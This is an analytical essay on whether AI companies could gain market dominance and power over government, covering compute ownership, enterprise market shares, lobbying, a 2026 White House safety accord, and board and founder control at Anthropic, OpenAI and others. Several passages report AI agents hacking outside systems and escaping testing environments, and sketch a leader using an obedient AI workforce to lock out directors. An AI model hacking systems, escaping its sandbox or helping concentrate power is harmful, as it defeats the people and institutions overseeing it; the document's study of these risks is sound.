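Firms that build on other companies' models were doing well in 2025. Businesses spent $19 billion on AI applications that year and $12.5 billion on direct access to models, according to *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025), a report from the investment firm Menlo Ventures. Startups earned almost $2 from applications for every $1 that established software companies earned. The figures for applications include the model makers' own products, such as ChatGPT Enterprise, so they don't only reflect the success of firms that build on others' models. But Cursor, which is one of those firms, overtook GitHub Copilot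 partly because it could offer the best model from any developer as soon as it came out, while Microsoft's choice of partners limited Copilot. A firm like Cursor is in danger if the best model is no longer for sale, but it benefits as long as several developers want its business.

Model makers could also pay to make their models the default. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* suggests that Anthropic might use money from its stock market listing to buy software firms, build Claude into their products and block other models. This is a consultancy's speculation, but a company could do this with today's AI, and customers would then find it much harder to switch models.

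### Who controls the chips

A company that owned most of the world's AI chips could deny its competitors the compute they need. OpenAI and Anthropic cannot do this, because they own very little of the hardware they use. The table gives estimates of compute use in December 2025 from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The figures are in millions of H100-equivalents, where one H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip.

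| Developer | Best estimate | Likely range | Main source of its compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Rented |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Its parent company |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Rented |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Its parent company |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | Its parent company |

OpenAI used about 28% of these five developers' total compute, and its lead over Google DeepMind is well within the margin of error. The figures are a year old, and all five have been adding compute since.

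Ownership of AI compute is more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, although its data miss some owners. Google alone holds about a quarter of the compute sold since 2022, and three quarters of that comes from chips it designed itself, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*. Further up the supply chain, two companies are close to monopolies. Nvidia had 83% of AI chip sales by value in early 2026, and Taiwan's TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced chips, Stead and Hobbs note.

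Google is therefore the frontier company best placed to use hardware against its rivals, but so far it has chosen to sell to them. Anthropic has committed to spending about $121.3 billion on Google's cloud, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). If Google cut Anthropic off, it would lose one of its largest customers, and Anthropic would probably move that spending to Amazon, with which it also has a large contract.

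SpaceX has more immediate leverage. It develops its own models but also rents data centre capacity to Anthropic, in a deal worth up to $45 billion that either side can end with 90 days' notice, according to the investment site InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude*. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* said that if Anthropic runs short of compute, it has to limit usage, delay new customers or pay more elsewhere. SpaceX could therefore hurt a competitor within months by ending the deal, without any advanced AI.

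OpenAI depends on a supplier too. About 81% of what it spent to deliver its services in 2025 went to Microsoft, according to leaked accounts discussed in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. So the companies with the best models have to share much of their income, and some of their power, with the companies that own the chips.

### Two investors, two market leaders

According to the most widely cited figure for the AI market, three companies account for 88% of business usage of language models. The figure comes from Tully and colleagues at Menlo Ventures, who put Anthropic first with 40% of spending. Menlo has invested heavily in Anthropic, as TechBriefly notes in *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in enterprise AI market* (2025).

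Another investment firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), put OpenAI first with about 56% of spending in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*. a16z is an investor in OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast*. The table compares Menlo's estimates for 2025 with what the companies in a16z's survey expected for 2026.

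| | Menlo, 2025 | a16z, expected for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | About 500 US business decision-makers | 100 technology heads of large global companies |
| Anthropic | 40% | 18% |
| OpenAI | 27% | 53% |
| Google | 21% | 18% |
| Others | 12% | 11% |

Each firm found that the company it had invested in was leading, so neither figure is a neutral measurement. But the firms surveyed different groups of companies, which could explain some of the gap without either having made up its numbers. Menlo also counted spending by AI startups, many of which used Anthropic's models for coding, while a16z asked only companies with revenue of at least $500 million.

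The two surveys differ less on how concentrated the market is. A standard measure is the number of equally large companies that would make a market just as concentrated, calculated by squaring each company's share, adding up the squares and dividing 1 by the total. Without the small suppliers, that number is 3.6 using Menlo's figures and 2.9 using a16z's.

Both also show customers switching suppliers. Menlo estimates that OpenAI's share of business spending fell from 50% in 2023 to 27% in 2025, while Anthropic's rose from 12% to 40% and Google's from 7% to 21%. A company can therefore lose nearly half its share in two years while its models are still among the best. According to EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality*, large companies often use several models side by side, which makes it easier to move work between suppliers.

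### High revenue and thin profits

Anthropic's revenue is the best evidence that one company might be pulling ahead of its competitors. It reached $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 12 times as much as a year earlier. OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the same quarter, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). Part of the difference comes from accounting, because Anthropic counts sales through its partners in full, as Axios reported in October.

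Rijo reports that Anthropic's existing customers now spend about nine times as much as they did a year ago. They may be becoming dependent on it, or they may simply like the product. Anthropic must keep paying for its data centres even if these customers leave, as they are free to do, which Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, describes as a risk to its profits. Its commitments, mostly for compute, total $895.4 billion, or about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate.

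Anthropic's growth has also slowed. Its revenue rose 47% from the second quarter to the third, after rising 144% in the quarter before (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Lower prices and discounts cost it about $600 million. It made an operating loss of $567 million, mainly because it had to rent expensive compute at short notice and match its employees' charitable donations. Excluding the donations and share-based pay, its profit was 15% of revenue, down from 19%. A monopolist would not normally cut its prices while its costs rise.

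OpenAI is in a much worse position. Its adjusted operating loss for the third quarter was $10.9 billion, The Next Web reported, which was more than its revenue. At the end of November its annualized revenue was about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. If investors stopped funding it, OpenAI could run out of money, and the market could become more concentrated without anyone achieving a technical breakthrough.

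Competition has pushed prices down at both ends of the market. Nolan's *What AI slowdown?* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic released cheaper versions of their flagship models within hours of each other in September. On 1 December, Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model that passed 65% of the tasks in Amazon's own coding test. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85% but cost ten times as much, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). If failures are easy to spot and a retry is as likely to work as the first attempt, Ergo completes a task for about an eighth of what Opus costs. That may make Ergo the better deal for ordinary programming. Smith's argument is strongest for lawsuits and cyberattacks, where there may be no second attempt.

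Investors became less confident in the autumn. The Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy index, fell 5.5% on 5 November, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Reuters reported that doubts about the returns on AI spending were one reason. A fall across the whole sector suggests that investors worried about AI profits in general. If they had expected one company to capture the whole market, its shares should have risen while its competitors' fell. Anthropic went public in November, and on 4 December its shares were about 45% above their initial price, but share prices reflect only what investors expect.

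### One winner, a few, or a price war?

From these figures, the market looks most like an expensive price war among a small group of companies. The same three companies lead both surveys, and the cost of compute keeps most newcomers out. But their ranking keeps changing, and the two largest independent companies both made operating losses in the third quarter. Much of the money goes to those who own or make the chips. The group isn't particularly stable either, since Meta and SpaceX have the compute to join it and OpenAI could drop out if its losses continue.

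No company is very close to becoming a monopolist, though Anthropic is the closest. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) put it ahead in June but warned that the lead "could be fleeting", since Google was planning to raise $80 billion for its own AI. Competitors can still catch up in this market, so even the weaker outcome, which requires that they can't, has not happened.

AI companies do have ways to become dominant without AGI, though. Anthropic has chosen who may use a powerful model, AI companies have started competing with their customers, and one company can withdraw a competitor's compute with three months' notice. A company with a larger lead could do all three much more aggressively, but none of them looks strong enough to create that lead while customers can buy a similar model elsewhere.

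AI that automates research might give one company dominant market power, and Anthropic thinks such AI may be close. The company told investors in its November filing that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", Rijo reports. If Anthropic speeds up and its rivals don't, last quarter's market shares will be of little use in predicting next quarter's.

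## Influence over government observed today

Even without a monopoly or AGI, AI companies can affect the laws that are supposed to restrain them. They do it through election spending, lobbying, expertise that regulators lack, government reliance on their systems, and the economy's dependence on their investment.

A company has influence over government if officials decide differently because of it, and control if they couldn't decide against it even if they wanted to. In the weaker outcome, one company regularly gets its way, and in the stronger outcome it has control. Even influence is hard to prove, because officials may have their own reasons for a policy that helps a company.

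### Election money

American groups called super PACs can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, whose backers include a16z and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it raised $125 million in 2025. It wants light national rules to replace state AI laws. Meta put about $65 million into its own groups, mainly for state elections. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

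The model for this spending is the cryptocurrency industry, whose super PAC Fairshake and its affiliates spent more than $130 million on the 2024 elections. The next year Congress passed a law on dollar-backed digital currencies that the industry wanted. But President Trump had also promised to support cryptocurrency, and his family had money in it, so nobody can say how much Fairshake's spending contributed to the law's passage.

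Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, spent more than all of these groups. He put over $250 million into the 2024 elections, mostly to help Trump, who then let him lead a drive to cut government spending. They fell out in June 2025, partly over a tax and spending bill that Musk opposed, and Congress passed the bill a month later. By September 2026, Musk was sitting at Trump's left at a White House lunch on AI (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Read the deal*). His money gave him access to Trump, and probably helped him regain it, but it didn't let him block the bill.

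### Lobbying, and what a delay is worth

The leading AI developers spend little on lobbying compared with older industries. The table shows approximate federal lobbying spending, based on the disclosures lobbyists must file.

| Who lobbied | Year | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2025 | $3 million |
| Anthropic | 2025 | $3 million |
| Meta, on all subjects | 2025 | $26 million |
| Oil and gas | 2024 | $150 million |
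| Drugs and health products | 2024 | $390 million |
| Finance, insurance and property | 2024 | $600 million |

The last three rows cover whole industries, so they don't show that a drug company lobbies more than Meta does. The disclosures also leave out advertising and most lobbying in state capitals.

The drug industry has a very large lobbying budget, which has given it a lot of influence over Congress but not control. In 2003 Congress barred Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, from negotiating drug prices. The industry defended that ban for 19 years, until Congress partly lifted it in 2022.

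For an AI company, a much shorter delay might be enough. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei argues that AI could go from an amusing toy to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" in the years Congress can take to pass a law. If he is right, a company facing a law that could stop it from becoming a Hyperpower would only need to delay that law until the company was too strong for it to matter.

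### What regulators don't know

AI companies also have influence because they know things that officials don't. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the American think tank the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal points out that the companies that build new models have most of the insight into those models' strengths and weaknesses. Governments may therefore be unprepared for a sudden advance or unaware of a serious vulnerability.

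He also compares public and private spending. The US government put about $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, while American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024. Private investment was 33 times as large, but it covers much more than research, so the comparison exaggerates the gap in expertise.

Trump gave the same problem as a reason to let the companies police themselves. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, he told reporters that the models are so complex that it would be very hard for outsiders to get into them. A company benefits when officials believe this, even if it never misleads anyone.

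It also benefits from deciding which problems outsiders hear about. In September 2026, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A regulator with no right to see such warnings could not have acted on them.

Governments can reduce this dependence without building frontier models themselves. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested some of the strongest models with their safeguards switched off, though it needs the developers' cooperation. California, New York and Illinois have passed transparency laws, and Amodei says Anthropic supported all three. He wants such laws to make developers disclose their safety procedures and tests and report critical incidents. Officials would still rely on companies to describe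 their own work, but a company that left out something important would take a legal risk.

### Governments as customers

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. A month later OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies their chatbots for $1 a year, so revenue was hardly the aim. An agency that rebuilds its work around a chatbot will find it harder to give up, and may listen more carefully to its supplier.

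The public may come to rely on these systems too. On 29 September 2026 the government launched America.gov, an AI chatbot that helps people find government services. Rugaber and colleagues report that people may soon be able to use it to apply for a first passport entirely online. If an agency closed its offices because the chatbot worked well, it could not quickly reopen them.

So far, though, the government's reliance on AI companies has not protected them. Segal notes that the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk while American forces were using its Claude model in operations in Iran. The government was willing to punish Anthropic perhaps because several other companies could sell it a similar model. Segal is more worried about weaker states, which a company could cut off from its models during a dispute over tax or regulation.

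### An economy that leans on AI investment

Politicians may protect AI companies because they fear a recession. Rugaber and colleagues report that spending on data centres and computer equipment has sped up the American economy and lifted the stock market, which has encouraged richer households to spend more.

Political scientists call this structural power. Companies that have it don't need to threaten officials, who can already see what would happen if investment stopped. Trump made this argument for the industry when he warned that local opposition could force data centres to move overseas.

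But this power belongs mostly to the industry as a whole. Suppose AI companies invest $400 billion a year in an economy of $30 trillion. If they all halved their investment, they would directly remove about 0.7% of output, or less if they import much of the equipment. If only one company halved its investment, and it was responsible for a quarter of the total, it would remove less than 0.2%. A president could ignore a loss that small, and competitors might take over the company's building sites.

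Local communities have some power over AI companies. Trump said AI executives had agreed to give more money to schools near data centres or help reduce energy costs. They would have little reason to do so if they could ignore local residents. Rugaber and colleagues describe the opposition to data centres as bipartisan, so the industry can't end it just by backing one party.

### The "morally binding" accord

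On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed a one-page safety agreement at the White House. It is called both the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the accompanying lunch, but their companies did not sign.

In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that the companies promised "four layers of controls and auditing". They would monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended, and would give their oversight staff enough authority to stop models from hacking other systems. Outside evaluators would assess the companies, and an independent committee of each board would review reports on the controls.

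These terms cover real problems, but the accord has no penalties or timetable. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told reporters that boards of directors would review the auditors' reports, so the people responsible for the company would be the first to learn of a failure. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

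Zuckerberg was also the accord's main author. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, traced the idea to a conversation between Zuckerberg and Mike Johnson, the House Speaker, when they sat next to each other at a state dinner for China's president the week before the signing. According to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), Zuckerberg then discussed principles with Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and sent round a draft before the lunch, while Huang gathered support. Two of Politico's sources said that Huang and administration officials helped shape the text.

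Courts, state governments and federal agencies keep all the powers they had before the accord. Plaintiffs in a California class action already accuse OpenAI of breaking state law over the Hugging Face hack. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, can sometimes act against companies that break public promises, although promises as vague as the accord's are hard to enforce.

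The accord gives no one new powers, so no official can use it to inspect a model or stop its release. Basu notes that it refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations", which leaves room for stricter rules but doesn't commit the government to any. Trump said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would deal with misuse, and Duball noticed that he left out the FTC.

Zuckerberg, the head of a regulated company, wrote the first draft of the voluntary agreement, and Trump adopted the result within days. This looks like a company writing its own rules, but Zuckerberg may not have changed Trump's mind about anything important. Trump already opposed federal AI legislation, and on the morning of the signing he promised never to "stifle the growth" of the technology. He also believes the United States is in a race with China that will have only one winner. Without Zuckerberg's draft, there might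 have been a different voluntary agreement or none at all.

The draft may have mattered more by relieving pressure. A series of incidents with AI agents had frightened the public, and some of the executives at the lunch had themselves called for a slowdown. David Sacks, one of Trump's AI advisers, presented the accord as proof that the companies were now "accepting responsibility". If it persuaded members of Congress that a law could wait, Zuckerberg gained a valuable delay. But Congress was already deadlocked, so it is hard to tell how much the accord added to the delay.

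The disagreement about the accord is mostly over whether self-regulation can work. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers the accord a positive step in many ways. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers could reduce the harm.

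### The Super Intelligence Force

Five days after the signing, Trump announced a federal Super Intelligence Force. He had just ordered agencies to say "super intelligence" whenever they mean AI, so the name doesn't necessarily refer to superintelligence. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) points out that the term has the same broad meaning in the accord.

Trump's Super Intelligence Force is meant to keep the United States ahead in AI and to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure (Stan, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, 2026). It answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. When Trump announced it, it had no budget or statutory authority, and he did not say what powers it would have (The News International, *Trump's Super Intelligence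 Force*, 2026).

Its four leaders do have powers, but these come from their other jobs:

| Leader | Government post | Earlier ties to industry |
|---|---|---|
| Jay Clayton | Director of National Intelligence | Served on the board of Apollo, an investment firm |
| Andrew Ferguson | Chairman of the FTC | None prominent; a lawyer by background |
| Emil Michael | Head of research and technology at the Pentagon | Senior executive at Uber |
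| Scott Kupor | Director of the federal personnel office | Managing partner at a16z |

Kupor has the closest tie. His former firm has invested in OpenAI and helps fund Leading the Future, so OpenAI's competitors might reasonably worry about what he hears in meetings. But a past job is weak evidence of how someone will act. Michael also came from the technology industry, and he works for the department that labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk.

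Ferguson's position is the oddest. Stan reports that Ferguson had opened an FTC investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, over agents that escaped their testing environments. He was also in the room when the two companies signed the accord. As a leader of the Force, he is supposed to coordinate with companies he is investigating as head of the FTC. Holding both roles could make him go easier on them, or give the White House a way to put pressure on them.

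The Force is poor evidence that companies have captured the government. It has no legal powers of its own, so it can't regulate AI companies, which suits those that want light rules. But it reports directly to a president who can use the powers of four agencies and may use them to reward some companies and punish others.

### Anthropic's testing law and its opponents

Anthropic wants a law that goes much further than the accord. Amodei compares it to the rules for aircraft, which must pass safety tests before carrying passengers. Developers would have to submit any model trained with more than a set amount of compute to a qualified outside tester. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three dangers worse. Developers would also have to protect their models against theft and report serious incidents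 promptly.

| | White House accord | Anthropic's proposed law |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | The six companies that signed | Developers of models above a compute threshold |
| Who evaluates | The companies and outside evaluators | A government agency, or private testers that the government authorises and inspects |
| What happens after a bad result | Boards review the reports; no penalties | The government can block the model's release |

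The part about automated research is the most relevant to the Hyperpower scenario because it covers the most likely source of a sudden, overwhelming lead. However, the government would act by blocking a model's deployment. If the final law defined deployment as public release, a company whose model failed the test could still use it for its own research.

Amodei acknowledges that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions, and that a technology's effects can be hard to predict until it is too late to manage them easily. He used to think these objections justified asking only for transparency, but now believes the dangers are clear enough for binding rules. Because officials could abuse the power to block a model, he would limit that power to the four risks and add protections against political favouritism.

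Meta and Nvidia have taken the opposite position. Zuckerberg has distanced Meta from calls for a slowdown, and he and Huang promoted the voluntary accord. These views fit their commercial interests, since Meta could lose a launch if a model were blocked, and Nvidia sells more chips when its customers build faster. Anthropic may have interests of its own, as Sacks has argued, although the proposed law would also let the government block Anthropic's models.

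Amodei wrote that Anthropic would put "substantial financial backing" behind its policy proposals, but so far it has achieved little at the federal level. Anthropic has the highest revenue of any independent AI developer, yet the president opposes the kind of law it wants, and in June the government made it switch off two of its models. This is strong evidence that the weaker outcome has not happened, because the company closest to leading the market regularly fails to get what it wants from the federal government.

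No other company gets everything it wants either. Much of the industry wanted a ten-year ban on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop it in July 2025. Nvidia had more success opposing export controls, which Anthropic supports. The government blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, but agreed that summer to let them resume in return for 15% of the revenue, and in December it agreed to allow sales of the more powerful H200.

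### If one company held most of the money

Adding up what every AI company spends on politics is misleading, because some of that spending offsets the rest. Suppose the industry spends $200 million on a fight over a testing law, with $120 million against the law and $80 million for it. The opponents' advantage is only $40 million, a fifth of the total. If one company instead spent $160 million and its rivals spent the other $40 million opposing it, its advantage would be $120 million. Political influence isn't this mechanical, but the effect would probably be very different in the two cases, even though the total is the same.

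Division among AI companies limits more than the influence of their money. If Meta tells a senator that testing would cripple the industry, she can ask Anthropic, which has the expertise to disagree. An agency that dislikes one supplier's terms can try another. If one company had absorbed or outgrown its rivals, all five channels of influence would become stronger. Officials would have no equally informed critic to call and no similar model to buy, and they would find a threat to cut investment much harder to ignore.

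A single company would also have more reason to spend money on influencing government. Today, a company that pays to defeat a law gives its competitors the same benefit, so each is tempted to let the others pay. A company with most of the market would keep most of the benefit.

A company could come to dominate its industry without AGI, for example if its main competitors ran out of money. It would then have influence over the government at most, because officials could still vote against it, investigate it or break it up. They might also be keener to do so, since a dominant company is an easy target for politicians. To control the government, the company would have to make those decisions impossible to carry out, and no amount of campaign spending does that while courts, police and soldiers still follow the government's orders.

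## Who commands the companies

If a company became too strong for any government to overrule, who commanded it would depend on the company's own rules and on whether its staff followed them. Charters and stock filings show who can hire and fire a leader, but not whom the engineers would obey in a crisis. The best evidence on whom they would obey comes from a dispute at OpenAI in 2023.

### Anthropic's two special shares

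Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose. When it went public in November 2026, it used two shares that nobody can buy on the market to keep nearly all control from its new shareholders.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a share in Anthropic that lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the trust as an independent body whose trustees have no financial interest in the company. When Anthropic filed the document in October, the trust had four trustees and one vacant seat, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The trustees were the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a Harvard physicist and Ben Bernanke, the former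 chairman of the Federal Reserve. The business ethics professor Ewan Kingston noted that the trust's appointees have made up most of the board since April.

Anthropic's seven co-founders hold the other special share through a company they own together. That share carries 50.1% of the votes on almost everything else that shareholders decide, including the election of the remaining directors. The owners of ordinary shares divide the other 49.9%, however many shares Anthropic issues. The founders can therefore defeat any of these proposals, even if every other shareholder supports it.

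Dario Amodei can't cast the founders' votes alone, because a majority of the founders has to agree. If they can't agree, their votes split in the same proportions as the ordinary votes. A proposal with 70% of the ordinary votes would then get 70% of the founders' votes too, and pass. Amodei owned only about 2% of the company in August, according to *Anthropic plans supervoting shares for its founders* (Dina, 2026). Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, but they won't lose their say over the special share by doing so.

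The founders' share disappears once their joint company has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. The trust's share has no end date, so Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects the trust to run Anthropic after enough founders have left. He thinks that until then the founders will largely run it and can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. Employees have their own class of stock, which carries a vote on only a few matters.

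For now, the directors can dismiss Amodei, and the trust can replace directors who refuse to. But the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management, as Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. They would probably depend on directors or staff to tell them if a chief executive was misusing the company's AI. The secret plot in Kastner's takeover story could be well advanced before the trustees had any reason to act.

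Anthropic's public benefit purpose doesn't specify when its directors should act. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) reports that experts told the Associated Press the company has wide leeway to decide how to measure whether it benefits society. Directors could cite the purpose to vote against a profitable but dangerous plan, or to vote for it, for example by arguing that humanity is safer if Anthropic stays ahead.

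### Who could dismiss the other leaders

Anthropic's arrangement is unusual. At two of its main rivals, one man already has most of the formal power.

| Company | Who chooses the board | Who could dismiss the chief executive |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The trust chooses most directors, and the founders' share normally decides the rest | The board, if the trust's directors want to |
| OpenAI | The non-profit OpenAI Foundation | The board, which has almost the same members as the foundation's |
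| Google | Shareholders of its parent company, Alphabet; co-founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin together have about half the votes | Alphabet's board, probably only if Page and Brin accept it |
| Meta | Shareholders; Mark Zuckerberg has more than half the votes | Nobody, unless Zuckerberg agrees |
| SpaceX, which owns xAI | Shareholders; Elon Musk's shares carry extra votes | Probably nobody, unless Musk agrees |

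Zuckerberg controls Meta while owning less than 15% of its shares. If Meta or SpaceX became a Hyperpower, one person would hold its power from the start. At Google, the people with the most votes don't run the company from day to day, so a chief executive who wanted power for himself would first have to win them over or escape their control.

None of these arrangements depends on how capable AI is. Founders can be impossible to dismiss at companies outside the AI industry too. But AI could change how much a leader can do with that position, since even Zuckerberg needs thousands of people to carry out his decisions.

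### The board that fired Sam Altman

In November 2023, a non-profit board controlled OpenAI and had no duty to put investors first. Four of its six directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. The board had the formal authority to do this, so its decision should have been final.

OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman but gave in and reinstated him within five days, because the company couldn't function without its staff. About 700 of its 770 employees had threatened to move to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. All but one of the original directors left the board.

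Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, argue that the directors achieved the opposite of what they wanted. They seem to have acted partly out of concern about safety, but they lost their seats, Altman returned, and several of the researchers who cared most about safety eventually left to found competing companies.

Something similar happened at Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker in the paper's title. The consumer goods company Unilever bought it in 2000 and gave independent directors the power to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors announced that they would not renew the licence of the firm that sold the ice cream in Israel. Unilever responded by giving that firm what it needed to keep selling there permanently. In both cases the directors had the right to make the decision but couldn't enforce it. Two cases are too few for a general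 rule, but they do show that a charter's strength depends on the people willing to act on it.

OpenAI's staff were defending a leader they admired, but many of them also expected to make money from a planned share sale that the crisis had put at risk. Their threat to leave was believable because Microsoft had the chips and money to let them continue their work elsewhere. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and one of the directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, signed the employees' letter demanding his return.

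The staff protected Altman from the board, the only body legally able to restrain him, even though people usually count staff among those who could restrain a leader. If the board had been right about him, the staff's power would have made things worse.

OpenAI reorganised in 2025, but its non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still appoints every director, and a foundation committee can block decisions about safety. However, Fried told Gioino that Altman selected the current board (*Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, 2026). Fried does not expect the board to do "anything crazy" soon, although he thinks its members are hardly more constrained than their predecessors were. The board therefore has strong formal powers over Altman, but it is less clear that its members would use them, or that he would lose if they did.

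Fried and Reiter prefer Anthropic's approach because, under the rules they studied in May, a large enough majority of stockholders could abolish the trust. They expect this "kill switch" to stop the trustees from doing anything as drastic as OpenAI's board did. They acknowledge that it also makes the trust less able to pursue its mission. If Mowshowitz has read the October filing correctly, the people who could overrule the trust are now the founders and employees, a coalition much like the one that brought Altman back to OpenAI.

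### A walkout at a company run by AI

Employees' threat to leave OpenAI worked because people did nearly all of the work. If 91% of them had left, roughly 91% of the work would have stopped. If AI did 95% of a company's work and the same share of employees left, the company would directly lose less than 5% of its work. That could still hurt badly if those people did something the AI couldn't, but the leader would have much less reason to give in.

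AI systems would also be unlikely to join the walkout. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Barak (2026), a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, worries about a government whose AI officials would not leak, blow the whistle or resign when told to go after its opponents. His point applies equally to a company, where an AI engineer can't leave for a competitor.

The chief executive would not necessarily win every dispute. Suppose AI had been doing most of OpenAI's work when the board fired Altman. If the directors could have cut off his access to the AI, the AI workforce would have strengthened the board, because the company would have kept running without him or the 700 employees who wanted him back. If the AI had still taken orders from Altman, his dismissal would have changed little, and he could have told it to lock the directors out.

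Power would therefore move from the staff to whoever controls the AI's permissions and training. Who can approve a new version of a model or change its instructions would matter as much as the voting rules in a stock filing. Companies that supply chips would not lose their leverage in the same way, because AI workers can't run without computers. Microsoft's position in the 2023 contest might even have been stronger with an AI workforce.

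Making an AI company's employees replaceable would not require AGI. AI would only have to do that company's research, programming and operations, and it could still be very bad at running a ministry or fighting a war. The company's leader might therefore escape his staff's control some time before he could escape the state's, and the government could still step in during that period.

### What two resignations changed

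Most employees who object to their company's actions can't bring 700 colleagues with them. In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit. He called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*.

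Coxon's departure drew a great deal of attention to AI risk. Robinson's was valuable because few people knew better how OpenAI's public account of its safety compared with what happened inside. Robinson had written the company's reports, and was therefore harder for outsiders to ignore than a critic who had never worked there.

Neither man could make his company change course by leaving. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. Anthropic completed its stock market listing two months after Coxon left. A company with thousands of employees can replace one researcher quickly, and the researcher who leaves loses access to its later work. If the most worried employees are the most likely to leave, those who remain may also be less inclined to object.

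Their complaints were about safety, so they are only indirect evidence of what would happen if a leader tried to seize power. Such a plot should alarm more people, and an employee who revealed it would give boards, courts and journalists something specific to investigate. But the employee would have to know about it, which becomes less likely as AI takes over the sensitive work.

### Rules for the models themselves

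If AI takes over the work of people who might refuse orders, perhaps it could also refuse. Anthropic has tried to write this into Claude's constitution, a document published in January 2026 that describes how the company wants Claude to think and behave.

Claude's constitution says that nobody seizes power alone, and that Claude should think of itself as one of the "many hands" needed to do it. Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters.

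Most attempts to gain power are legitimate, so Claude has to tell the difference. The constitution suggests looking at three things:

- **Process:** does the person use fair methods, such as winning an election or making a better product, or rely on fraud and coercion?
- **Accountability:** can courts, elections or a free press still check the power?
- **Transparency:** does the person act openly or depend on concealment?

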